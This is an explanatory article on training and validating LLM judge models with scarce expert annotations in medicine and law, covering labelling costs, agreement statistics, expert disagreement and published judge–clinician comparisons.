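# Training Judge Models from Scarce Expert Annotations in Specialist Domains

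## What is a judge model, and why are expert labels scarce?

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems. Developers use judges because current systems produce long, open-ended text, and no answer key covers every acceptable way to write a discharge summary or a piece of legal advice. Human readers can assess such text, but slowly. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE are quick, but they count the words that a text shares with a reference, so a radiology report that drops the "no" from "no fracture" still scores well.

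Using a language model as a judge is already common in medicine. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 that used one to judge clinical or health-related output. In medicine, law and science, the verdicts of qualified people are the ones that count, so a judge model is useful only as far as it matches them. Checking or improving that match requires expert labels. An expert label is one score or verdict that a specialist gives to an output, either as a whole or on a single criterion.

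### One answer in three formats

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen is fine for a few days, with food, up to the dose on the packet. The reply sounds sensible but is dangerous, because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

In the simplest format, the judge receives the question, the reply and a set of instructions, and returns a single score. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and writes out its reasoning before the number. A good judge might give the ibuprofen reply a 2, with a sentence about bleeding, while a judge that put too much weight on the advice about food and dose might give it a 7. Some prompts also include a reference answer,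 which helps when the judge may lack the necessary knowledge.

In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two replies and returns the better one. Here the rival reply might warn about bleeding, suggest paracetamol and tell the patient to call the clinic that monitors the warfarin. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used this format with both physicians and judges, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". They then subtracted each system's losses from its wins. Choosing is easier than scoring because nobody has to decide what a 7 means. But a win does not show that the reply was safe, since both replies may be bad.

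The third format breaks the task into criterion-by-criterion verdicts under a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted HealthBench, a public set of health conversations with physician-written criteria, to Japanese practice. Their judge receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion with its points, and returns "met" or "not met". A rubric for the warfarin question might look like this:

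| Criterion | Points | Verdict on the ibuprofen reply |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +8 | Not met |
| Suggests paracetamol as the safer first choice | +5 | Not met |
| Tells the patient to check with the clinic or a pharmacist | +4 | Not met |
| Gives a dose limit | +3 | Met |
| Calls the combination safe | −9 | Met |

The criteria this reply meets add up to −6 points out of a possible 20, so it scores −0.30. The rival reply meets the first three criteria and scores 17 out of 20, or 0.85.

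According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), this format removes two weak points, because the judge neither compares outputs nor has to pick a well-calibrated number. Single scores are still hard to avoid in some work, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives educational feedback as one case that needs an absolute judgement. Feng and colleagues object that a rubric fixes in advance what makes an answer good, and they cite earlier work in which head-to-head comparison was more accurate in fields that demand high expertise. Experts also have to spend time writing a rubric before any judge can apply it. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria that cover HealthBench's 5,000 conversations.

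### Why ordinary readers cannot stand in for specialists

Ordinary readers' preferences are a reasonable standard for general chat, since most people can tell whether a travel plan answers their question. But most of them would probably like the ibuprofen reply too, so their preferences are not a reliable standard for medical advice.

Experiments support this. Participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied AI replies to people in distress, looking for places where the AI simply endorsed the writer's reading of events or emotionally amplified it. Two clinically trained raters agreed on 30 such instances. Lay raters, using a simplified version of the same rubric, caught 18 of them by majority vote (60%, with a 95% interval of 42%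 to 75%). The sample is small, but these raters had been told to look for the behaviour and still missed much of it.

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), researchers who tried out systems that answer questions about scholarly papers had a similar worry, that believable fabrications could mislead readers. One of them checked whether an answer came from the main text or a figure, and went back to the paper to see whether the system had cited the right sections, which only someone who can understand the paper can do.

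Confidentiality also limits who may label the data and which judges may read it. Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025), in *CancerGUIDE*, used lung cancer patients' records. Although the records carried no names, their licence did not allow public release, and the team kept all processing inside its own secure cloud. Feng and colleagues used questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence, a clinical search tool. They left out any question that might contain protected health information and had a language model lightly rewrite the rest to remove identifying details. Such precautions can also remove the awkward details that make real cases hard.

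### What expert time costs

The highest price comes from the *CancerGUIDE* project, in which thirteen oncologists traced 121 patient records through the US treatment guidelines and recorded the correct path for each. The average record was about 55,000 characters long and took 46.5 minutes to label. At $500 an hour, that is roughly $388 per record. The team puts the total at more than 130 hours, which comes to over $65,000 at that rate. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites oncologist labelling at "up to $500 per hour", but that figure comes from this one project, which bought its labels through a contractor. It is better read as an upper limit than as the usual rate.

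Other projects paid much less. Hisada and colleagues spent about 860,000 yen on some 80 physician-hours, or 10,750 yen an hour, which is less than a quarter of the American figure at any recent exchange rate. *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for legal consultations, paid two experts with master's degrees in law $15 an hour. In one task, each expert spent 15 hours deciding whether 800 consultations contained enough detail, or about 28 cents a label. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) gave ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists a $75 gift card each. The price of a label therefore depends at least as much on what the expert has to read and decide as on the hourly rate.

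Labels from non-specialists cost even less. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying $416 for labels on 5,000 TikTok comments, about 8 cents per comment. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowd workers together cost about 41 pence per example. A judge model costs less than any of these annotators. Hisada and colleagues list commercial judges at $0.0008 to $0.006 per verdict, so a case with 13 criteria costs about one to eight cents. They ran 110,808 judge verdicts to score 18 systems on two versions of their benchmark, while their physician set contained 997 verdicts.

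Paying experts does not fully solve the shortage. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 American physicians on behalf of Feng and colleagues and offered payment; 214 responded and 149 finished, a completion rate of 1.2%. The questions spanned 30 specialties, so most specialties had only a handful of doctors. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), which covers a range of academic disciplines, paid 38 experts $48,700 in total and spread each person's work over 30 to 60 days to prevent mistakes from fatigue. Labels also go out of date as guidelines change, the medical literature grows, and developers replace the system whose answers the experts scored.

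### Training, testing and correcting

An expert label can do three jobs, and it matters a good deal which one a project gives it.

Developers can use labels to train a judge, which here means changing it in any way based on the labels. They can reword its prompt, derive a rubric from the experts' comments, or train new weights, often with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

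Developers can also use labels to test a judge, by running it on items that experts have scored and comparing the verdicts. The labels on these items must be held out of training, because a judge tuned on forty labels will match those forty better than new ones. In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell and colleagues split their expert-labelled data 70/30. They used the larger part to fit a classifier that predicts whether an AI's treatment recommendation is right, and the smaller part to check it. Choosing between judges is also a mild form of training. Hisada and colleagues compared nine judge configurations on their 997 physician labels and reported the best one's agreement on those same labels, which slightly overstates how well it would agree with physicians on new items.

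The remaining use of expert labels is to correct the judge's results without changing the judge. If a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers, and its pass rate is six points higher than the experts' on 200 of those answers that they also scored, the developer can report a pass rate of about 74%. Prediction-powered inference formalizes this correction statistically and adds a confidence interval. The simple version works only if the 200 answers are a random sample of the 10,000. Labels used to train the judge are unsuitable because its errors are likely to be smaller on those answers than on others.

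Testing a judge can by itself use up a small supply of expert labels. If a judge agrees with experts on 90 of 100 random items, the margin of error is about six points; with 30 items and the same agreement rate, it is about eleven. Unell and colleagues note in *Metric Match* that checking a judge runs into the same shortage of labels that made people want one. Their cost model multiplies labels saved by the time per label and the hourly rate. Saving 25 labels at five minutes each and $500 an hour saves $1,041.67. At 46.5 minutes each, the time a *CancerGUIDE* record took, the saving would be about $9,700.

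### How to measure agreement

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, or scores within a stated tolerance. It is easy to understand, but it can easily make a poor judge look good. For example, if experts pass 90 of 100 answers and a judge passes all 100, the agreement rate is 90% even though the judge caught none of the ten bad answers.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that chance alone would give:

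κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two raters kept their overall pass rates but gave verdicts independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. In the example, p_o is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.90 × 1.00 on "pass" and 0.10 × 0 on "fail", so p_e is also 0.90 and kappa is 0.

Macro-F1 also exposes this failure. For each verdict, precision is how often the experts agree when the judge gives it, and recall is how often the judge gives it when the experts do. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For "pass", precision is 0.90 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.947. For "fail", the judge has no correct verdicts, so F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.47, so the rare verdict counts as much as the common one.

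Now compare a stricter judge, which fails all ten bad answers and also, wrongly, ten good ones:

| | Judge that passes everything | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.62 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Bad answers caught | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The agreement rate does not distinguish these two, and a lower rate does not always mean a worse match. Pairs of physicians in Hisada and colleagues' project who judged the same criteria agreed only 75.6% of the time, but kappa was 0.51 because "met" and "not met" were about equally common.

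Quadratic-weighted kappa measures how well two raters agree on a scale, and it penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between their scores to the average squared gap expected by chance, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. Feng and colleagues show why it is worth reporting beside an agreement rate. Their physicians agreed 74% to 77% of the time, counting ratings within one point of each other as agreement, but random ratings on a five-point scale would agree 52% of the time by that rule. Weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five questions, and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. The paper describes the upper range as moderate to high, but it would be fair by the usual textbook bands.

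Kappa is unstable when one verdict is rare. Suppose experts fail two answers in 100. A judge that passes all 100 has a kappa of 0, but correctly failing just one of the two would raise its kappa to 0.66. Chi and colleagues give this instability as one reason for recording first whether a behaviour occurs, and only then how severe it is.

### The right order at the wrong level

Correlation measures describe how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's r measures how closely the scores follow a straight-line relation, and Spearman's ρ does the same with ranks instead of scores. Kendall's τ is the share of item pairs that the two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All three range from −1 to 1, and none changes if one rater scores every item higher by the same amount.

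Suppose experts score five answers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10, and a judge scores them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Every correlation is 1, but the judge is two points too high each time, so the exact agreement rate is zero and weighted kappa is 0.5. With a pass mark of 6, the experts pass two answers and the judge passes four. This judge would work well for choosing the best of the five, but it would be a poor guide to whether any of them is good enough for a patient unless someone first measured the two-point shift and subtracted it.

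Some judge models are too lenient and others too harsh. In *CLExEval* (2026), a test of clinical reasoning, judges often passed answers that human experts had agreed were failures. Even the strictest judge, GPT-4o-mini, passed nearly half of them, though it dates from 2024 and the rate may not carry over to current models. Hisada and colleagues tried nine configurations, all built on 2026 models, and each scored cases lower than the physicians did, by an average of between 0.05 and 0.22, where 1 is full marks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a low reasoning setting, had the highest rank correlation with the physicians' case scores, at 0.78, but scored cases 0.14 too low on average. Qwen3.8-27B had a slightly lower correlation, at 0.74, but scored them only 0.05 too low.

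## How far do experts agree with one another?

Whether a kappa of 0.5 between a judge and a physician is a good result depends on how well two physicians agree on the same items. If two specialists often reach different verdicts on the same answer, no judge can match both of them. Researchers therefore usually measure how closely experts agree with one another, then check whether the judge agrees with them about as closely.

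A judge can exceed this figure by agreeing with experts more closely than they agree with one another. Suppose each expert's score is a shared view of the answer's quality plus a personal error, and that the errors are independent and equally large. If any two experts correlate at 0.70, one expert will correlate at about 0.76 with the average of two colleagues, because averaging cancels some of the colleagues' errors. A judge that reproduced the shared view exactly would correlate at 0.91 with that average and at 0.84 with any single expert. Under these assumptions, the highest correlation a judge can reach with a single expert is the square root of the inter-expert correlation.

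A judge can match a panel's average more closely than a panel member does just by being less erratic, without greater expertise in medicine or law. But if the experts share a blind spot, a judge with the same blind spot will still be scored as correct.

### Physicians grading HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 with grading criteria written by 262 physicians, who gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. To find out whether a model could apply such criteria, OpenAI also had physicians grade replies themselves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the physicians. For each verdict, a physician saw a conversation and a model's reply, and marked one of 34 shared criteria "met" or "not met". The verdicts cover 29,511 combinations of conversation, reply and criterion, 94% of which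 had exactly two graders.

The graders agreed on 77.5% of cases. They chose "met" 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases, so the graders' kappa is roughly 0.36. The Japanese physicians in Hisada and colleagues' project reached a kappa of 0.51.

In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report a macro-F1 of 0.569 to 0.730 between HealthBench physicians and 0.572 to 0.706 between model and physician. Two graders marking at random with equal pass rates would get 0.5, so the lower end of both ranges is close to chance. Li, Akhtar and colleagues conclude that expert disagreement sets "fundamental performance ceilings" for judges. They also cite MedHELM, a set of medical tasks on which a jury of models had an intraclass correlation (a measure of how closely raters'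 scores match) of 0.47, against 0.43 among clinicians. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this small lead to the models' greater consistency, which fits the arithmetic above, and doubt that it reflects better judgement.

Physicians' disagreements on HealthBench depend mostly on the particular case, not on a few unusually harsh or lenient graders. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion, and the remaining 81.8% to the particular case. When they removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

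Graders disagreed more when a case lacked information than when the medicine itself was uncertain. They split on 28.0% of conversations that a separate group of physicians had tagged as lacking context or ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Clearer and more complete test cases should therefore reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, since these tags explain only about 3% of its variation. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. The data cannot settle this because no physician graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies and repeated their own earlier diagnosis of atypia, a borderline category, only 53% of the time.

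### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding, yes or no, whether a judge can substitute for an expert. Two similar ranges of macro-F1 are not enough to decide this. The procedure needs at least three human annotators and between 50 and 100 items.

Researchers leave out one expert at a time. On each item they measure how close the judge comes to the remaining experts, and how close the left-out expert comes to them. For verdicts, closeness is the share of the remaining experts who gave the same verdict. For numerical scores, it depends on the distance from their scores. Let ρ_f be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out expert, and ρ_h the share on which the expert does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats that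 expert if a significance test supports

ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

Here ε is a tolerance that researchers allow the judge because it costs less than a person. Suppose the judge does at least as well as the expert on 70% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 80%. The judge loses if ε is 0, but with enough items it wins if ε is 0.2, even though the expert is the closer match. A generous tolerance is hard to defend in medicine or law, where specialists are hired for their judgement.

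The winning rate, ω, is the share of experts whom the judge beats, after a correction for multiple significance tests. The judge passes if ω is at least 0.5, although Calderon and colleagues suggest that the threshold can be higher in high-stakes fields.

Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXAM*, applied this test with ε set to 0. LEXam is a benchmark built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Three legal experts with Swiss master's degrees in law independently scored the same 50 randomly drawn answers from 0 to 10. Their scores correlated at 0.70 on average, with a weighted kappa of 0.49 and a mean gap of 1.95 points. Fan, Ni and colleagues call this agreement substantial, but a kappa of 0.49 is usually classed as moderate.

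The judge was a panel of three models, GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, and its score was the lowest of their three. It came closer than each left-out expert to the mean of the other two on most answers:

| Left-out expert | Judge closer | Expert closer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 36 | 14 |
| Expert 2 | 34 | 16 |
| Expert 3 | 37 | 13 |

All three differences were statistically significant, so the winning rate was 1.

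With 50 items, no ties and zero tolerance, a judge needs about 32 wins against each of three experts to beat them all. A judge with a long-run win rate of 60% reaches 32 wins against a given expert only about one time in three, so a failure on 50 items is weak evidence against a judge. A pass is more informative because it shows that, on answers like these, the judge tends to be closer to two experts than the third expert is.

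This result does not show that the judge's mistakes are harmless, because counting wins ignores the size of each miss. A judge could win 36 comparisons narrowly and be five points out on the other 14. If one answer in 25 contains a dangerous error, a sample of 50 will include only about two such answers. Fan and colleagues also compared several judges on these 50 answers, which makes the one they adopted look slightly better than it is. Three lawyers with the same national training cannot represent the whole profession.

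Calderon and colleagues' procedure also requires the same people to label every item, which busy specialists often cannot do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, swaps one of them for the judge's label, and recalculates the panel's agreement. By default, the judge passes if the data show that the swap raises disagreement by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. Of 201 judge-dataset pairs, 71 passed with a standard prompt and 95 passed when each judge used its best prompt.

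The newer test still needs at least three human labels per item, so it could not be used on the great majority of HealthBench cases. Omar and colleagues also recommend it only where chance-corrected human agreement is at least 0.2. Below that level, there is too little agreement among the experts for a judge to preserve.

### One judge, two agreement rates

Changing the reference can alter a judge's apparent quality more than switching to a better model would. Li and colleagues, in their review of 134 healthcare studies, mention a judge that agreed with at least one expert at a rate of 0.83 but with the majority of experts at only 0.51. The figures come from *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), in which four medical experts and GPT-4 each read 246 pairs of summaries of patients' questions, medical answers and doctor–patient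 conversations. For each pair, they picked the better summary or declared a tie.

The experts agreed very little with one another. All four gave the same verdict on 19% of pairs, and at least three did so on 54%. Average pairwise kappa between experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across the five datasets and exceeded 0.2 on only one.

This disagreement inflates the 83% figure. When experts split, at least two of the three possible verdicts count as correct. Since they split on about 81% of pairs, a judge that picked verdicts at random would match at least one expert at least 60% of the time. Random picks would match a single majority verdict about a third of the time, while GPT-4 matched it 51% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with individual experts ranged from 37% to 51%. Chen and colleagues present the 83% as evidence of alignment with experts, but the majority figure is the fairer summary,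 although it too depends on a panel that disagreed on most pairs.

### Ways to merge conflicting scores

A project that trains or tests a judge on conflicting scores has to decide what the target is.

A majority vote suits "met" and "not met" verdicts from an odd number of experts. Two experts who disagree have no majority, and four can split evenly. Chen and colleagues treated a two–two split as a tie. On 12 of their pairs, two experts preferred each summary and GPT-4 called a tie, so GPT-4 counted as matching the majority even though no expert had called a tie.

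Averaging works better for scores on a scale because it cancels some personal error. Under the assumptions used earlier, with experts correlating at 0.70, the mean of three experts' scores correlates at about 0.94 with their shared view, compared with 0.84 for one expert's score. But a mean can hide the most important fact about an answer. If one physician gives an answer 8 out of 10 and another gives it 2 because she has noticed a drug interaction, the average of 5 suggests a mediocre answer, and a judge trained on that average learns nothing about the interaction.

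Discussion can reveal that kind of reason. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, studied passages picked out of European Court of Human Rights decisions to explain why the court had found a violation. Four legal experts first labelled three pilot decisions separately, then met to resolve their disagreements and revised the guidelines. They repeated this in three more rounds, with four, two and three new decisions. Among other changes, they had to define more precisely when a passage "supports" a conclusion.

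After those twelve pilots, a single expert assessed the 30 sets of passages in the main study, and these verdicts became the reference for three judge models. The best kappa between a model and the expert was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.71. Because no second expert assessed the same 30 sets, we can't tell how much of the shortfall was the judge model's error and how much was one lawyer's personal view. Even when experts have agreed on guidelines, researchers still need to measure agreement afterwards. Discussion also takes a lot of the experts' time, and a confident or senior colleague may win an argument without being right.

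The remaining option is to keep all the scores. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that this lets a benchmark distinguish a model that is wrong from one whose answer agrees with a minority of physicians. It also keeps a group's views from being hidden in a merged score. Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass their test while fitting a smaller group of annotators badly, and they suggest running the test separately for each group when the labels record each annotator's group. The difficulty is that keeping all the scores takes many experts per item. Two verdicts on an item can show that people disagree, but not whether the wider profession would divide evenly or nine to one.

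For most projects with scarce labels, it is sensible to have several experts score a shared subset, discuss their disagreements to fix the rubric, and store their original scores alongside the judge's training targets. The original scores usually can't be recovered after the discussion if they weren't stored, and storing them makes it easy to merge them later.

### Should some items have several acceptable ratings?

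All these methods start from one rating per expert. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) questions this. Under the usual forced choice, a rater must pick one option even if two seem reasonable. The alternative is a response set, in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable.

Forced choice can make two different situations look the same. Suppose ten physicians assess whether a reply "explains the risks clearly", and five choose yes and five choose no. All ten may have thought either verdict was defensible but had to pick one, or five may have been sure the explanation was clear and five sure it was not. A judge that returns "yes" has made no mistake in the first situation but has contradicted half the panel in the second. Response sets distinguish the two situations, and they also keep researchers from penalizing a judge for a habit, such as choosing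 "yes" when in doubt where physicians tend to choose "no".

One objection to accepting more than one answer comes from the HealthBench data, in which real medical uncertainty barely raised disagreement but missing information doubled it. If most avoidable disagreement comes from badly specified cases, it may be better to fix the cases than to accept two answers to them. Another objection is that every extra acceptable rating makes the judge's task easier, as the 83% in Chen and colleagues' study shows, so a developer could make a weak judge look strong by accepting more answers. Finally, accepting both answers as reasonable does not settle whether a hospital should release or withhold a reply.

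Response sets are best justified for matters of degree, such as tone, clarity or the right amount of detail, and when the experts mark the alternatives as reasonable. A split vote alone does not establish that both verdicts are acceptable. If two physicians call a reply safe and a third has spotted a fatal drug interaction, the third may be right, and a scoring rule that accepts either verdict would give a judge credit for missing the interaction.

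## How closely do judges agree with experts before any adaptation?

Most judges in medicine are prompted general-purpose models. Of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 43 used a judge with no medical specialization. Such judges can agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another when checking whether a particular fact appears in a summary. They often fall short of that level when rating the overall quality of an answer or choosing the better of two texts.

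### Two reviews of medical judges

In their review of 134 healthcare studies, Li and colleagues collected three kinds of figures on how closely judges matched experts:

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

A median kappa of 0.78 is high. Physicians grading HealthBench replies reached only about 0.36 with one another. But the figures in the table come from at most 36 of the 134 studies, just over a quarter, and from fewer if any study appears twice.

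Those studies are probably not typical. A team that finds its judge disagreeing with experts can rewrite the prompt, switch models or drop the judge before publishing, and readers never see the first result. Researchers can also choose which figure to emphasize. The 0.94 correlation for DeepSeek-R1, for example, covers one of the five dimensions in a psychosocial safety rubric. Someone citing Chen and colleagues' study of medical summaries could report either 0.83 or 0.51. The range in the table starts at 0.66, so the review either left that study out or used the higher figure.

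The table also includes results from judges other than single, unadapted models. One of the higher correlations, 0.83, comes from a small model that its developers had fine-tuned for checking medical text, and the agreement rate of 0.96 comes from a panel of four models. The three medians also come from different sets of studies, so the gap between the medians of 0.83 and 0.78 does not show how much agreement is due to chance. One study reported an agreement rate of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 for the same data. The kappa was lower because one rating was much more common than the others.

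In their review, Li, Akhtar and colleagues report agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 on semi-structured assessments and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. They cite only four studies for each of the first two ranges. The last range seems to combine two measures that aren't directly comparable, since its ends match an intraclass correlation of 0.47 from MedHELM and a macro-F1 of 0.706 from HealthBench. Elsewhere, the review gives a range of 0.47 to 0.90 for diagnostic reasoning.

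The order of the three groups is more believable than the numbers, because the larger review found a similar pattern. A judge that checked 13,290 separate statements in hospital summaries agreed with clinicians 89% of the time, compared with 73% for a judge that applied a mental-health counselling rubric. But the evidence behind both reviews is thin. In the MedJUDGE review, 13 of the 49 studies involved no human experts, and the other 36 involved a median of three.

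### Tasks with a checkable answer

Judges agree most with experts on tasks that are close to clerical. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 extracted diagnoses from a model's answers, found the position of a given diagnosis in a list, and decided whether a clinician's argument had made the model change its answer. One clinician with at least five years' experience checked the judge on each task, and F1 was always at least 0.97.

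Matching one diagnosis to another is a little harder. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a physician checked a judge's verdicts on 200 cases without knowing whether a person or an AI had made each diagnosis, and agreed with 96.5%. Most disagreements were about how specific a label had to be, such as whether "pneumonia" matches a possible lung infection or tumour progression.

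A judge can also do well when experts have agreed on a small set of categories. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested a judge that sorted AI answers to patients' questions about surgery into the same four categories as physician reviewers. The judge agreed with the physicians' reference verdicts 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85.

The first two results rest on one clinician each, so they don't measure how well a second clinician would have done. They also test only a small part of what experts do. For example, a judge can correctly find "pneumonia" third in a list of diagnoses without assessing whether it belongs there.

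*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* offers a better test because it compares a judge with individual physicians. Both decided whether a clinical summary contained a given fact, and the reference was the majority vote of seven physicians. On summaries from one system, a panel of ten models reached a kappa of 0.81, while a single physician reached 0.67. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.01 to 0.29, so the panel was at least about as good as one physician, but the data don't establish that it was better. On summaries from a second system, the panel led by only 0.02. Single models did clearly worse than the panel, so these results don't show that any one model would match a physician.

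*Artificial Authority*, a review of judges in healthcare, gives a plausible reason for results like these. When a task concerns something observable in the text, the line between pass and fail is fairly explicit, and a judge can apply the rubric consistently.

### Ratings of quality

Judges can agree with experts as closely on subjective criteria, such as empathy, as on objective ones, such as accuracy. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a judge with a senior ophthalmologist and a resident on a sample of 640 ratings of AI answers to patients' questions about their eyes. The judge's kappa with the senior ophthalmologist was 0.79 on both accuracy and empathy, while the two doctors' kappa with each other was 0.66 on accuracy and 0.65 on empathy.

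The judge's agreement with the doctors dropped on completeness. Its kappa was 0.44 with the ophthalmologist and 0.47 with the resident, compared with 0.57 between the two doctors. A weak model or a careless doctor can't easily explain the drop, since the judge and the raters were the same for all three criteria. One possible explanation is that raters have to decide what a full answer would have contained, and an ophthalmologist and a language model may decide differently. An explicit list of required points would leave them less to decide.

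The largest direct comparison of individual criteria is less favourable to judges. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used 524 questions from community health workers in Rwanda, each answered by five AI systems and a local clinician, for a total of about 3,000 answers. Six Rwandan general practitioners with three to five years' experience worked in two groups of three. In each group, two doctors scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, then discussed any scores more than one point apart while the third supervised.

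Five judge models scored the same answers. Their prompt contained the full rubric and four examples of human scores, but Williams and colleagues did not tune it. They counted a judge as equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs:

| Judge | Criteria on which it was equivalent to the doctors (of 11) |
|---|---|
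| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 |
| MedGemma | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 |

GPT-5 was harsher than the doctors on eight criteria, and Gemini was more lenient on eight. No judge was equivalent to the doctors on potential for demographic bias. A panel that weighted the judges equally was equivalent on only one criterion. The best panel with weights fitted to the doctors' scores was equivalent on five, but Williams and colleagues tested it on the same scores they had used to fit it, so it would probably do worse on new answers.

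The test compares average scores, so the poor result of four criteria out of eleven doesn't measure how often the judge and doctors disagreed about individual answers. A judge that scored half the answers a point too high and the other half a point too low would pass. It would fail if it scored every answer 0.3 points too high, even if it ranked them all correctly.

Weighted kappa measures agreement more directly. It averaged 0.22 between a judge and a doctor, 0.32 between two doctors and 0.53 between two judges, so the judges agreed with one another more than with the doctors they were meant to stand in for. The comparison is slightly unfair to the judges, because the doctors' scores came after a discussion that the judges could not join. The doctors' kappa was only 0.32 even though discussion had brought their scores to within one point of each other, which suggests that most of the scores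 were bunched in one part of the scale.

These results look very different from those of OpenAI's own test of HealthBench, in which GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 shared criteria. Williams and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the rubrics, since HealthBench's met-or-not-met criteria are much more specific than the eleven broad, five-point criteria used in Rwanda. The two projects also used different tests of equivalence. Matching the HealthBench physicians is not very demanding, since they often disagreed with one another.

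Like the Rwandan comparison, another large study found that AI evaluators disagreed with experts. In this study by Shi and colleagues (2026), cited in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), more than 400 physicians rated real, de-identified cases from several medical centres, and their ratings differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. With that many physicians, a few eccentric raters are unlikely to explain the difference.

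### The format of the verdict

A judge can do well in one evaluation format and badly in another. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six models with downloadable weights on German hospital documents. They chose such models because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies. The judges scored summaries of medical reports and nursing notes, looked for harmful errors in letters to cancer patients, and chose between pairs of discharge summaries. Clinical experts in the relevant specialties supplied all the reference labels.

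Pakull and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's coefficient, which corrects for chance as kappa does but is more stable when one verdict is rare:

| Task | Agreement between judges and experts |
|---|---|
| Scoring report summaries | 0.62 to 0.87 |
| Scoring nursing summaries | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| Finding errors in patient letters | 0.52 to 0.88 |
| Choosing between discharge summaries | 0.20 to 0.50 |

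Pairwise choice was the weakest format for every judge. The experts also found it harder, but not by enough to explain the judges' weaker results. The experts' coefficient for choosing the more complete summary was 0.51, while the judges' ranged from −0.06 to 0.39. For identifying the summary written by a person, the experts' coefficient was 0.93 and the judges' ranged from 0.12 to 0.81. Part of the problem was that the judges reversed between 17% and 34% of their choices when the two summaries swapped positions. Pakull and colleagues calculated that replacing the expert panel with a judge would change 41.7% of the pairwise winners, which is not far from the 50% expected from a coin toss.

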